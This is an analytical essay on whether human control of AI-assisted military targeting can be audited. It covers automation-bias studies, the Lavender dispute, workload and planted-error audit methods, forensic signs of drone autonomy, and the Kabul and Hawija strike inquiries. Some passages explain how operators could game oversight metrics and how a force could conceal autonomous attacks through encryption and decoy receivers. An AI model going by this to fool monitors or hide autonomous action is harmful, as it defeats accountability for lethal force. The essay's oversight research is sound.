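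The information condition has a different weakness, because an operator can carefully study a report that is false. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts a CNN report that American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship during the war with Iran after an analyst using AI produced an "entirely false" account of its cargo. Military planes were in the air before anyone found the error. An officer with the time, training and authority to refuse that operation could still have approved it. To check this condition, an auditor has to trace the operator's information back to its sources.

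### What experiments show about automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) measured it in a simulated drone campaign in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed, and participants answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants it could be wrong, and its disagreement was random.

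| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Answers reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

These figures probably overstate what a trained crew would do. Participants relied on their memory of a picture they had seen for under a second, and they were only about 55% confident on average, so a second opinion was useful to them. Holbrook and colleagues say the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures, and they call for studies with military samples.

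In the first experiment, people who gave way to the robot were about 48% confident in their new answer, almost exactly as confident as they had been in the old one. They went along without being persuaded. This matters for audit because a command log would contain the same entry for them as for someone with no doubts.

Apparent expertise can sway people even when they get no reason for a recommendation. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants had to pick out a terrorist from a group of people. At first, virtually nobody chose person C. Half of the participants then learned that an AI had named C, and 35% of that half chose C. Those who did explained that they trusted the AI, and many wrote that it did not make mistakes.

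Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, studied people closer to those who will do this work. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university. These people came from a 2022 survey by Horowitz and Kahn, published in 2024, which gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries.

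Cadets changed their answers less often than the public. The paper gives two sets of rates, 6.5% against 11.6% in its main comparison and 14% against 23% in its summary tables, but in both the cadets' rate is roughly three-fifths of the public's. Cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still undergoing testing, while the public's rate hardly changed. In the easier rounds, members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials. That figure appears to be a share of all trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right, so it may not be as much better than the drone simulation's results as it looks.

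Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets have better calibrated trust in AI, and they think military education may be the reason, though they say they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that the comparison group was worse at the task and so had more reason to take advice. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the comparison group identified 52%, barely better than chance. Kahn and colleagues say their tests control for individual differences, but the switching rates above are not adjusted for these differences. The results are encouraging about cadets taking a twelve-minute survey, but they are much weaker evidence about an operator in the tenth hour of a shift.

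More accurate software may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 500 good recommendations in a row has reasonably learned that checking rarely finds an error.

People can also trust a machine too little and constantly monitor or override it, according to *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 articles on autonomous weapons. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A log full of human overrides therefore does not prove good judgement either.

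### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known claim about rubber-stamping in a real war concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people in Gaza as suspected militants. Its output goes to an officer for approval, much as a drone's proposed target would. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an account based on interviews with six intelligence officers. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm the person was a man. The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), personnel reportedly treated the system's outputs as if they were human decisions.

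The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the army's own directives. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting, say that the first reports of decisions within seconds were likely incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept.

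The Lemkin Institute, which works to prevent genocide, considers twenty seconds too short for meaningful control, which has to account for any foreseeable change in circumstances. That is probably right for a strike on a house. But the length of the check may matter less than its content. An officer can easily establish in twenty seconds that a voice on a recording is male, but this check would not catch the most likely error, mistaking one man for another, even if the officer spent five minutes on it.

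If Kahn and colleagues' footnote is right, approval times would not record the main decision, which is how high a confidence score an attack requires. A commander who lowers that threshold puts more innocent people on the list before any officer looks at it. An auditor would need the threshold, the date it changed and the name of whoever changed it.

### The September 2026 hearing

The same worry came up in Congress on 16 September 2026, at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, none representing the armed forces. They came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

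*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that witnesses argued human approval may not be enough to ensure control. AI is doing more of the work of identifying and recommending targets, which leaves people less time to intervene. According to a Russian summary by Lenta.ru, the article also said that as the time from detection to strike shrinks, it becomes hard to establish in an audit whether an operator meaningfully distinguished the target. The question is then whether the operator had enough time, information and authority to choose.

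Retired commanders tend to draw the line elsewhere. In a Task & Purpose article, the retired general Joseph Votel favours using AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people. David Deptula, who planned the air campaign of the 1991 Gulf War, says the critical distinction is whether AI supports or controls the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

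The distinction is sensible, but a log does not show it, because in both cases the software proposes a target, a person approves it and a weapon is used. Dorsey (2026) makes a related complaint in *Testing the Limits*, that AI companies' "red lines" focus on fully autonomous weapons and so divert attention from the tools that already help people select and validate targets.

### What an auditor can infer from times, files and workload

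Decision time is the obvious indicator, but it is better evidence that an operator did not review a proposal properly than that they did. An operator who approved a proposal after eight seconds did not watch all of the 40-second video that came with it. Two minutes would have been long enough to watch it three times, but the operator may have been doing something else. Even a quick approval may be justified if the operator already knew the target.

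If the record shows that an operator never opened the civilian harm estimate attached to a proposal, that is strong evidence that they did not weigh it, unless someone briefed them aloud. But if they did open the file, that is only weak evidence that they read it.

The number of drones per operator is more robust. If each of the twelve drones in the earlier example proposed one target every ten minutes, their operator would receive 72 proposals an hour. If trials had shown that a proper check takes 60 seconds, those proposals would need 72 minutes of checking, so the operator could not have checked them all properly. With four drones, the checks would take 24 minutes. Averages can mislead, though, because four drones that reach the same column of vehicles may send four proposals within a minute. The auditor therefore needs the time of each proposal as well as the number of drones.

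On-the-loop drones are especially hard to audit because they attack unless someone objects. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* used a simulator in which one person manages many aircraft and can accept, reject or ignore each recommendation. With an on-the-loop drone, ignoring a recommendation would have the same effect as accepting it. The log would be identical whether the supervisor watched and silently agreed or had left the room. A force could require the supervisor to acknowledge each attack, but that would bring the system most of the way back to having a person in the loop.

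The rejection rate is the easiest measure of independent judgement to misread, although it seems the most direct. Suppose two units each receive 1,000 proposals and approve 98% of them.

| | Good software, careful operator | Poor software, rubber stamp |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong proposals rejected | 20 | 2 |
| Correct proposals rejected | 0 | 18 |
| Proposals approved | 980 | 980 |
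| Wrong targets approved | 0 | 98 |

The careful operator rejected every error and nothing else. The rubber stamp rejected every fiftieth proposal without looking, and so hit two of the errors by luck. In general, if *e* is the share of proposals that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong proposals the operator rejects, and *f* the share of correct proposals the operator rejects, then

approval rate = 1 − [*ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*]

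The log supplies one number, and the equation has three unknowns. An auditor cannot solve it without evidence from somewhere else.

The outcome of an attack is poor evidence of whether a person judged the target. Often nobody can establish who was in a burnt-out vehicle, and a unit that counts every doubtful case as an enemy makes its software look better than it is. Even a certain outcome doesn't settle whether someone judged well. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009 in which radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. He authorised them to fire, and two American soldiers were wounded. Ramos had weighed the evidence and was still wrong, whereas an operator who approves every target without weighing the evidence can be right for months.

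### Testing operators with planted errors

An air force can deliberately include wrong recommendations to test whether an operator rejects them. Suppose instructors run a simulator session with 200 recommendations, 40 of which are wrong, such as a tractor labelled as a rocket launcher. If the operator rejects 36 of the 40, the detection rate is 90%.

With only 40 trials, that rate is uncertain. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range for an observed proportion *p* in *n* trials as

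(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 40, it runs from about 77% to 96%. The operator might miss one wrong recommendation in 25, or nearly one in four. Testing ten such operators and finding the same 90% overall would narrow the range for the group to roughly 87% to 93%, if their results were similar enough to pool.

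The test includes correct recommendations because an operator could detect all 40 errors by rejecting everything. Suppose this operator rejects 8 of the 160 correct ones, or 5%. We can then estimate *d* and *f* from the test, which we could not do from the live log.

The auditor can then compare the simulator test with the live log. An operator who behaved in the field as in the simulator would reject about 5% of proposals even if the software never made a mistake. If the live log shows an approval rate of 98%, the operator rejects only 2%, which is below the 95% interval around the 5% estimate (2.6% to 9.6%). The pictures in the field may be clearer, or the operator may check less when no instructor is watching. The auditor now has a specific discrepancy to investigate, which neither the test nor the log would have revealed alone.

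The simulator test overstates how well people catch errors, because a fifth of its recommendations are wrong and people find errors more easily when they are common. In a 2005 laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. An operator who catches 90% of errors in the simulator may catch far fewer when the software errs once a week. Longer sessions with rarer errors would be more realistic, but collecting 40 trials would take many hours.

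Planting errors in live work would avoid this. Airport software already inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener notices them. Doing the same in an armed drone's console would be risky, because a safeguard would have to stop the attack every time an operator approved a false target. It is safer to plant errors earlier, for example among the detections an analyst reviews in a reconnaissance drone's video, if the system removes each one before it can reach a target list.

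### What happens once people know the measure

If a rule sets a minimum of 30 seconds per approval, operators will soon wait out the 30 seconds and then approve. If it requires them to open the harm estimate, they will open it and close it without reading it. A minimum rejection rate is worse, because an operator short of rejections at the end of the month has a reason to turn down good proposals. Even a crew acting in good faith will do only what inspectors count if it has too many proposals and a commander who wants speed.

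Operators can adapt to planted errors in the same way. If the instructors always use tractors, operators will learn to look for tractors. The test therefore needs new material, some of it from real software errors, and people outside the unit should choose it.

Some patterns are harder to fake. An auditor can ask independent analysts to rate the difficulty of a sample of proposals, then check whether the operator spent longer on the hard ones and rejected more of them. The tired operator from the opening example would spend the same few seconds on every proposal and give the same answer. To fake the expected pattern, an operator would have to tell hard proposals from easy ones, which takes some of the attention the rule is meant to secure.

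A console could also record the operator's own judgment of the picture before showing the software's label. In both the drone simulation and the West Point study, people answered before they saw the advice, so the researchers could see who changed their mind and when. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation before the recommendation, or showing it only on request, and note that steps of this kind reduced overreliance in a study about planning healthy meals. Such a delay would take seconds that a crew under missile attack does not have. The operator's first answer may also become less independent over time. In the third experiment of *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI went on making its errors after the researchers took it away.

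### Is this enough to audit judgement?

Indirect evidence is arguably enough to show that people are judging targets. Courts infer what people knew and intended from what they did. For a drone force, it would be enough for an auditor to show that operators had a manageable workload, saw the relevant material, caught most planted errors and treated hard cases differently from easy ones, without proving that each approval was thoughtful. The West Point results give this view some support because they show that researchers can measure how people respond to the quality of advice.

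The opposing view is that such indicators reward the appearance of judgement. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that speed and automation bias turn nominal supervision into rubber-stamping. Good-looking figures could make this worse, because the force would have numbers to show a parliament while the software still chose the targets. The force would probably also set the thresholds itself.

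An auditor can sometimes show that the conditions for judgement were absent, without establishing what anyone was thinking. For example, an auditor can find that an operator with twelve drones could not have checked every proposal, and the unit cannot change that finding by recording more clicks. Similar findings are possible for a unit that never opens the harm estimates, or whose operators miss half of the planted errors. The critics underrate such findings, but they are right that a unit can game any single indicator with a published threshold, and that no combination of times and clicks can prove that a particular lieutenant judged a particular truck properly.

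The operator is the best remaining source for an individual attack. Within a day or two, an investigator can replay the screen recording, ask what the operator looked at and why they approved the attack, and compare the answers with the recording. The investigator can detect some wrong answers this way, such as when an operator says they checked the yard for civilians but the yard never appeared on the screen.

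## What can outsiders establish without the military's help?

UN investigators, journalists and enemy forensic teams usually cannot question the operator or ask for the engagement record. They work from wreckage, radio signals, video and witness accounts. In an essay based on *Sherlock Drone*, a longer paper written with Marcel Plichta, Kallenborn argues that arms control for autonomous weapons should rely on such evidence. Checks on production would reveal little, because even hobbyists have built paintball turrets that choose their own targets. But armies lose drones in huge numbers, so their opponents can collect them and take them apart.

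Most of the evidence available to outsiders concerns whether a drone could select targets by itself, rather than whether it did so in a particular attack, which depends on the mode in use.

### Signs of autonomy and their other explanations

Kallenborn suggests most of the signs in this table. Each has at least one explanation in which a person chose the target.

| Sign | What it supports | What else could explain it |
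|---|---|---|
| No radio receiver | Nobody steered the drone by radio | A pilot used a fibre-optic cable, or the drone flew to fixed coordinates |
| An AI chip | The drone could run target-recognition software | The chip recognised landmarks, or tracked a target that a person had picked |
| Target-recognition software | The drone could pick out certain kinds of object | The software only suggested targets to a pilot |
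| A flight log without pilot commands | The drone flew itself | Someone entered the route and target before take-off |
| A reaction too fast for a person | Software made that movement | The software was following a target that a person had picked |
| More drones at once than the crews could steer | Software flew most of them | Each drone followed a route entered beforehand |
| A group that adapts to unexpected events | Software on board responded to them | An operator redirected the group |

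Kallenborn calls it strong evidence of autonomous operation if a drone seems unable to receive remote input. Such a drone does fly without human control, but a person may still have chosen its target, as with the Shahed, which needs no input after launch. A large number of drones can also suggest autonomy, because one operator can direct only so many, but Kallenborn concedes that hundreds of drones on preprogrammed satellite-navigation routes would look much like hundreds making their own decisions. He therefore also looks for changes of behaviour in response to events.

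A drone's reaction speed can indicate that software steered it without showing whether a person chose the target. Suppose a bystander's phone, filming 30 frames a second, shows a drone turning towards a truck three frames, or a tenth of a second, after the truck emerges from behind a barn. A person needs about twice that long to react to something they see, even without any delay in the radio link, so software almost certainly made the turn. But the pilot may have marked the truck before it went behind the barn, leaving the tracking software to find it again, and the video would look the same as if the software had chosen the truck itself.

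Kallenborn recommends combining clues, which helps only if they are independent. Suppose investigators recover 1,000 drones, of which 100 selected their own targets and 900 attacked targets that people had selected. All 100 self-targeting drones have an AI chip, and so do 540 of the others, so a drone with a chip has a 16% chance of being self-targeting (100 in 640). Suppose also that 125 of the drones have no receiver, of which 80 are self-targeting and 45 fly to fixed coordinates that people chose. A drone without a receiver then has a 64% chance of being self-targeting (80 in 125). If those 45 drones all use a chip to recognise landmarks, also finding a chip leaves the chance at 64%, because every drone without a receiver has one.

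The best evidence of a drone's operating mode is its data, which is also the easiest evidence to destroy or hide. Kallenborn notes that sophisticated military drones may have self-destruct functions and encryption to keep investigators out. After an explosion, investigators can sometimes identify a chip on the circuit board even though the memory that held the flight log is beyond recovery. If the drone is intact but its data is encrypted, they can list every component without learning what it did on its last flight. Even a readable log may be inconclusive, because an entry such as "automatic" often describes how the drone was flying, not who chose its target.

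### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known attempt by outsiders to establish whether a weapon operated autonomously concerns the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone with rotors, made by the state-owned company STM. In 2020 Turkey was supporting the government in Tripoli against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in eastern Libya. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by remotely piloted combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", and named the Kargu-2 as an example, alongside other loitering munitions. It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

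This well-known passage is not very specific. The "or" leaves open which kind of drone carried out any given attack. The sentence about programming may describe how troops had set up the drones in Libya or only paraphrase what the product can do. The panel gave no date, place or casualty count for a Kargu-2 attack. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel did not say for certain that such systems had killed anyone. In the panel's text, 27 March 2020 is the day Libya's prime minister announced the offensive, though some later accounts give it as the date of the attack.

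A footnote lists the sources for this whole part of the panel's report: confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission, two published analyses of the war, the panel's own continuing analysis and social media commentary. It mentions no radio recording and no examination of a drone's software, though the confidential sources may have had either. To show that the cargo ship Bana had delivered weapons, the panel printed the ship's track, a fuel receipt from Tripoli and photographs of howitzers on board, but it offered no comparable evidence of how anyone had operated the Kargu-2.

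The difference probably reflects the panel's job, which was to document breaches of an arms embargo. Sending the Kargu-2 to Libya was a breach whatever mode its operators used, and the panel lists the transfer as a Turkish violation identified on 27 May 2020. The panel therefore did not need to settle which mode they used, the question that later made the passage famous. It also had little help from Turkey, which either did not answer its enquiries about arms supplies or answered without detail.

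Turkish sources replied through the press. Military sources told Al-Monitor that forces had used Kargu-2s in Libya several times (*Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'*, 2021). They said that the drones flew to the target area autonomously and that operators on the ground then decided whether to strike. STM's chief executive, Ozgur Guleryuz, said that an operator presses a button and can cancel the attack at any time before impact, according to The EurAsian Times (2021). He said that the drone used autonomous technology only to navigate and to tell people, animals and vehicles apart, and that "we are not there yet".

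Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence industry agency, also denied autonomous attacks but conceded more about the technology, saying "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field" (TurDef, *Demir Denies UN Report*). According to Al-Monitor's summary, STM's own description of the drone included an autonomous mode for attacking without a data link. The denials are therefore weak on capability, because they conflict with the maker's marketing. STM's and Demir's claims about which mode was used in Libya are only assertions, since these statements included no operator's video or command log to support them.

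The sharpest criticism of the panel came from the analyst Olivier Dujardin, in Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*. He asked how anyone could have known that the drones had no data link. A witness would have needed equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals and advance knowledge of their frequencies. Dujardin suspected that the panel had extrapolated from the manufacturer's documents. His point about radio evidence still stands, although his other argument, that the technology did not yet allow such attacks, has held up poorly.

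Even an intact Kargu-2 recovered from the battlefield might not have shown whether an operator controlled its attacks. STM offered the drone with both manual and autonomous modes, so investigators would have expected to find software for both. They needed a readable log from the drone or a recording of the radio traffic during an attack. Turkey could have released its operators' recordings, but a few videos of properly controlled attacks would not have shown how crews conducted their other attacks.

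### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026, several outlets reported the first confirmed killing of soldiers by fully autonomous drones. They were referring to a test near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, that the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy had described to New Scientist. Wilkins reports in *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers* that the quadcopters flew to the front and loitered for about ten minutes. They then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "terminator mode" and attacked whatever their software recognised as a target.

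By his account, the drones sent back no video. People learned the result when human-piloted drones later flew over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Neither Wilkins nor Small Wars Journal cites published footage from those later flights or any examination of wreckage, so the public account rests on the developer's word.

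If published, the follow-up footage could show two bodies and a damaged truck, but not what had hit them. Artillery and piloted drones were also killing people around Chasiv Yar in 2024, so an investigator would want video of the same ground just before the test, the remains of the quadcopters and a list of other strikes in the area. The order to launch would show who had authorised the test, but only Ukraine's forces could supply it.

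Little evidence supports the word "confirmed". Wilkins uses it in his headline but ends with the condition "if Kokhanovskyy is to be believed". An AI-generated summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), calls the test the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems causing deaths in combat. Small Wars Journal is more careful, using the phrases "if confirmed" and "if accurate".

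Nobody outside the test can currently check Kokhanovskyy's account. He may well be telling the truth. The technology existed, and Tom's Hardware reports that he described the test at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, even though Ukraine officially fields no such weapons. But he makes drones for a living, so he has a reason to present them as effective.

Outsiders may be able to verify what a drone saw or targeted while operating under jamming without a pilot, because some drones fail to explode and their memory can still be readable. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's claim that such verification becomes impossible is therefore too strong.

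### A Russian drone taken apart

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone hit a wall near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Ukrainian specialists examined wreckage from this attack and others in the city. The New York Times reported their findings in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026).

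The drones had cameras but no antennas, and they contained a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software. Air defence commanders guessed from this that the drones were autonomous. The computer's memory was not encrypted, so the examiners could read it. They found stored images of terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera picture to stay on course. Ukrainian officials said they also found code that showed the kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise and attack, such as propane tanks.

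Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by the independent Russian news site, adds that the drone was flying in a group of about six and that none of them was transmitting radio signals. A drone that sends its pilot live video by radio has to transmit, so the lack of signals and the missing antennas together make a radio pilot very unlikely. A drone piloted through a fibre-optic cable would also transmit no radio signals, but an examiner who opens the drone can look for the cable's connector.

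The remaining explanation is that the drone flies to fixed coordinates. Such a drone could also lack an antenna, and it could use a camera, a Jetson computer and terrain images to navigate when jamming blocks satellite signals. Only the target-recognition code is evidence against this explanation, so the case for autonomous target selection depends mainly on the code.

The contents of the drones' memory are the hardest part for outsiders to check. Reporters photographed the computers in two recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model from the pictures. For the memory contents, Kramer relies on Ukrainian officials, who represent a party to the war. An independent laboratory could examine a copy of the memory, and Conflict Armament Research already does comparable work on drone components. Kramer says that the forensic team examined debris from the strike that killed the three people,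 but Meduza points out that the Times article does not show the wreckage of that drone.

If the officials read the code correctly, people programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station, and the software was to pick the object to hit once the drone got there. Kramer's sources think the drone was most likely heading for the propane tanks, but they cannot be certain because it hit the wall first.

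Interpretations of the same hardware can differ widely, as they do for another Russian drone, the V2U. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* cites Ukrainian analysis of intercepted V2Us that found no components for operator control but enough computing power to run AI software. It also reports that V2Us have been observed selecting targets independently and flying in groups that coordinate through visual markings. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. A source quoted in UAS Vision's *Russia's New AI Shahed‑136 Drone Uses NVIDIA Jetson Orin AI Processor* says the V2U's Jetson computer is used for terminal targeting, "essentially functioning as a self-guiding warhead". A self-guiding warhead may pick its own target or follow one that a person picked. The computer is consistent with both descriptions, so CSIS's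 stronger conclusion depends on the missing control components and the observed behaviour.

### When capability reveals the mode

The Zaporizhzhia examination provided evidence of the drone's operating mode only because the drone apparently had just one. If a drone cannot receive commands, nobody can have ordered or stopped its attack after launch, however carefully the crew planned it. The Kargu-2 could take commands, so proof that it could attack alone would not have shown that it did. The same ambiguity applies to any drone with both a radio link and target-recognition software, because it would be hard to tell from outside whether the software had only finished a pilot's attack or the crew had switched the drone to selecting targets itself.

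A force that wanted to hide autonomous attacks could easily encrypt the drone's memory and fit a receiver that nobody used. Investigators would then depend on evidence from the moment of the attack, above all recordings of radio traffic. Ukraine's air defence network monitors drone signals, but most places where drones kill people have no such network. Even a recording of a live video link would show only that someone could have been watching, since software might still have chosen the target.

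Intercepted orders can be better evidence, because they may specify the drone's operating mode. Kallenborn includes them among his sources, along with official policies and the way a force trains and organises its drone units. Governments usually hold the intercepts and seldom publish them, for fear of revealing how they listen. Policies are more often public, but they describe what crews should do, which may differ from what they do.

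Outsiders can more easily disprove a government's general claim about its drones than confirm that it kept a rule. If a government says that all its drones need an operator's order for each attack, a single recovered drone with target-selecting code and no way to receive an order would be strong evidence against the claim. No number of recovered drones could prove the claim, because a working receiver shows only that an operator could have sent an order.

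## What happened when past strikes were investigated?

Official investigators can obtain evidence that outsiders rarely see, such as the operators' video and sworn answers from the crew. Their past inquiries are the best available test of what an audit achieves in practice. Drones carried out the strikes in Kabul in 2021 and on Reyaad Khan in Syria in 2015, as well as those that US Senate staff reviewed on video. The Dutch air force bombed Hawija from crewed F-16s in 2015, and American cruise missiles hit a school in Minab in 2026. None of these investigators was checking a rule written for drones, but they had to reconstruct who knew what before an attack, as an auditor of a drone force would.

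### The drone strike in Kabul

On 29 August 2021 an American drone killed ten civilians, including seven children, at a house in Kabul. Thirteen Americans had died in an attack at the city's airport three days earlier, and officials at first said the strike had prevented another. On 17 September they admitted the strike was a mistake, a week after The New York Times published evidence that the driver they had followed was an aid worker.

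Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, reviewed the Kabul strike first. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin then ordered a second review by people outside the strike planners' chain of command, according to Coffee or Die's *'Evidence of a Child' Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led it. He interviewed 29 people in 45 days, 22 of them directly involved in the operation, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *'Confirmation Bias' Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*.

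Said had an unusually full record of the strike. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) reports that his team reviewed the communications of the people who conducted it, along with the data and intelligence they had used. Over eight hours, a strike cell in Qatar had made a series of wrong assumptions about the target. Video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound. Said told reporters that the strike team "100% did not pick up on the child", according to CBS News.

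The video alone shows only that someone could have seen the child. Said's stronger conclusion must rest on what people told him and on their messages at the time. He also knew that children had died, and he had weeks to search footage that the strike cell had to interpret within hours. To find out whether the team should have noticed the child, an investigator could show the same video at normal speed to other analysts who don't know the outcome and count how many see the child.

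Said found no violation of law and no criminal negligence. He described an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that he also cited execution errors, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs). He did not recommend discipline and left that decision to the chain of command. In December 2021 the Pentagon announced it would punish no one.

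The strike would have satisfied a rule that a person must order each attack, since people chose the target and fired. Their judgement failed, and only a review of the video and the conversations could reveal that. The review also showed that if 22 people each contribute a little to an error, a forum looking for one culpable officer may find none. A rule like the one in Schiff's bill, which requires a named, accountable commander for each engagement, would at least give the forum somebody to question.

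The Pentagon published a fact sheet but kept the full report classified to protect sources and methods, so outsiders could not check Said's reasoning. In January 2023 The New York Times published details from Central Command's earlier investigation, which it had obtained through a lawsuit. Within three hours of the strike, military analysts had assessed that it had killed at least three children. The recording and the first review had both worked, but the public heard a different account for almost three weeks.

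### Hawija and the video that turned up late

On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in the Iraqi city of Hawija. The explosion killed at least 70 civilians, according to the Dutch government. *Committee Sorgdrager*, by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, which did its own research in the city, gives a toll of at least 85.

The government gave parliament a detailed account only in November 2019. Parliament then called for an independent inquiry, and the defence minister set up a commission under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister. It reported in January 2025, almost ten years after the attack. Dutch officials had approved the strike after an American assessment that civilian casualties were unlikely at night. The commission mainly concluded that the officials had lacked intelligence information and had knowingly taken risks.

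The commission also examined whether anyone could have stopped the attack on Hawija. Jeanine Hennis, the defence minister in 2015, had told members of parliament that the pilot could have aborted the mission if worried about the risks. The commission found that the weapons were deployed remotely and the pilot had no say, according to Dutch News' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025). An auditor of a drone force would look for this kind of error, in which a minister says someone can intervene but that person cannot. The commission was independent enough to contradict the minister, which a debrief inside the ministry might not have done.

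On 27 March 2025, two months after the commission reported, Defence Minister Ruben Brekelmans told parliament that his ministry had found video taken by a Dutch F-16 on the morning after the attack. The commission watched it four days later, according to the minister's letter, *Reactie Commissie Sorgdrager F-16 videobeelden Hawija* (Netherlands Ministry of Defence, 2025). The commission had asked for this footage during its inquiry but had not received it. The minister apologised and said he would inform the public prosecutors.

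The video was clear daytime footage. In a letter about it, Sorgdrager's commission, formally the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, wrote that the explosion had wiped out the whole industrial zone, not just the complex that held the target, and had destroyed part of the nearest residential district. The commission left its main conclusion unchanged but sharpened several others, including its criticism that the after-action report was incomplete on civilian casualties.

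Dutch after-action reports go on to prosecutors, so an incomplete report can mislead people far outside the unit. The missing video was independent evidence that someone could have used to check this report in 2015.

Brekelmans ordered two further investigations. In one, a commission under Brouwer had to reconstruct what happened to the footage between June 2015 and March 2025. Its task included explaining why nobody had found the footage earlier and how the ministry had handled Sorgdrager's requests for it, according to the Dutch government gazette (Staatscourant, 2025). The other, an internal ministry inquiry, examined whether the detachment commander had written his after-action report carefully, completely and truthfully. The Netherlands Ministry of Defence (2025) said it would not publish the result because the inquiry concerned an individual. Sorgdrager's commission reopened its work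 on its own initiative and delivered an addendum in January 2026.

The commission's difficulty was that it depended on the ministry to search for the footage. Storage was evidently not the problem, since the ministry still had the footage after almost ten years. An inspecting body that had received a list of every recording and its hash in 2015 could have told the commission that the file existed. But Gubrud and Altmann's sealing scheme would not have put this video on the list, because the scheme covers the attack itself and the aircraft that filmed the video flew over the next morning. A rule modelled on their scheme should therefore also cover the recordings a force uses to assess damage.

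The government denied liability but, after a vote in parliament, set up a €4 million compensation scheme for the region. Just Security reports that Brekelmans, responding to the commission, acknowledged its judgement that the compensation had come "too little and too late".

### When legislators watch the video

Both the Kabul and Hawija inquiries followed public scandals. Staff of the US Senate's intelligence committee tried something closer to routine audit. Dianne Feinstein, then the committee's chair, said in February 2013 that its staff had held 35 monthly meetings with officials to review drone strike records, including video. The Los Angeles Times had reported in 2012 that staff from the House and Senate committees visited CIA headquarters once a month for these reviews.

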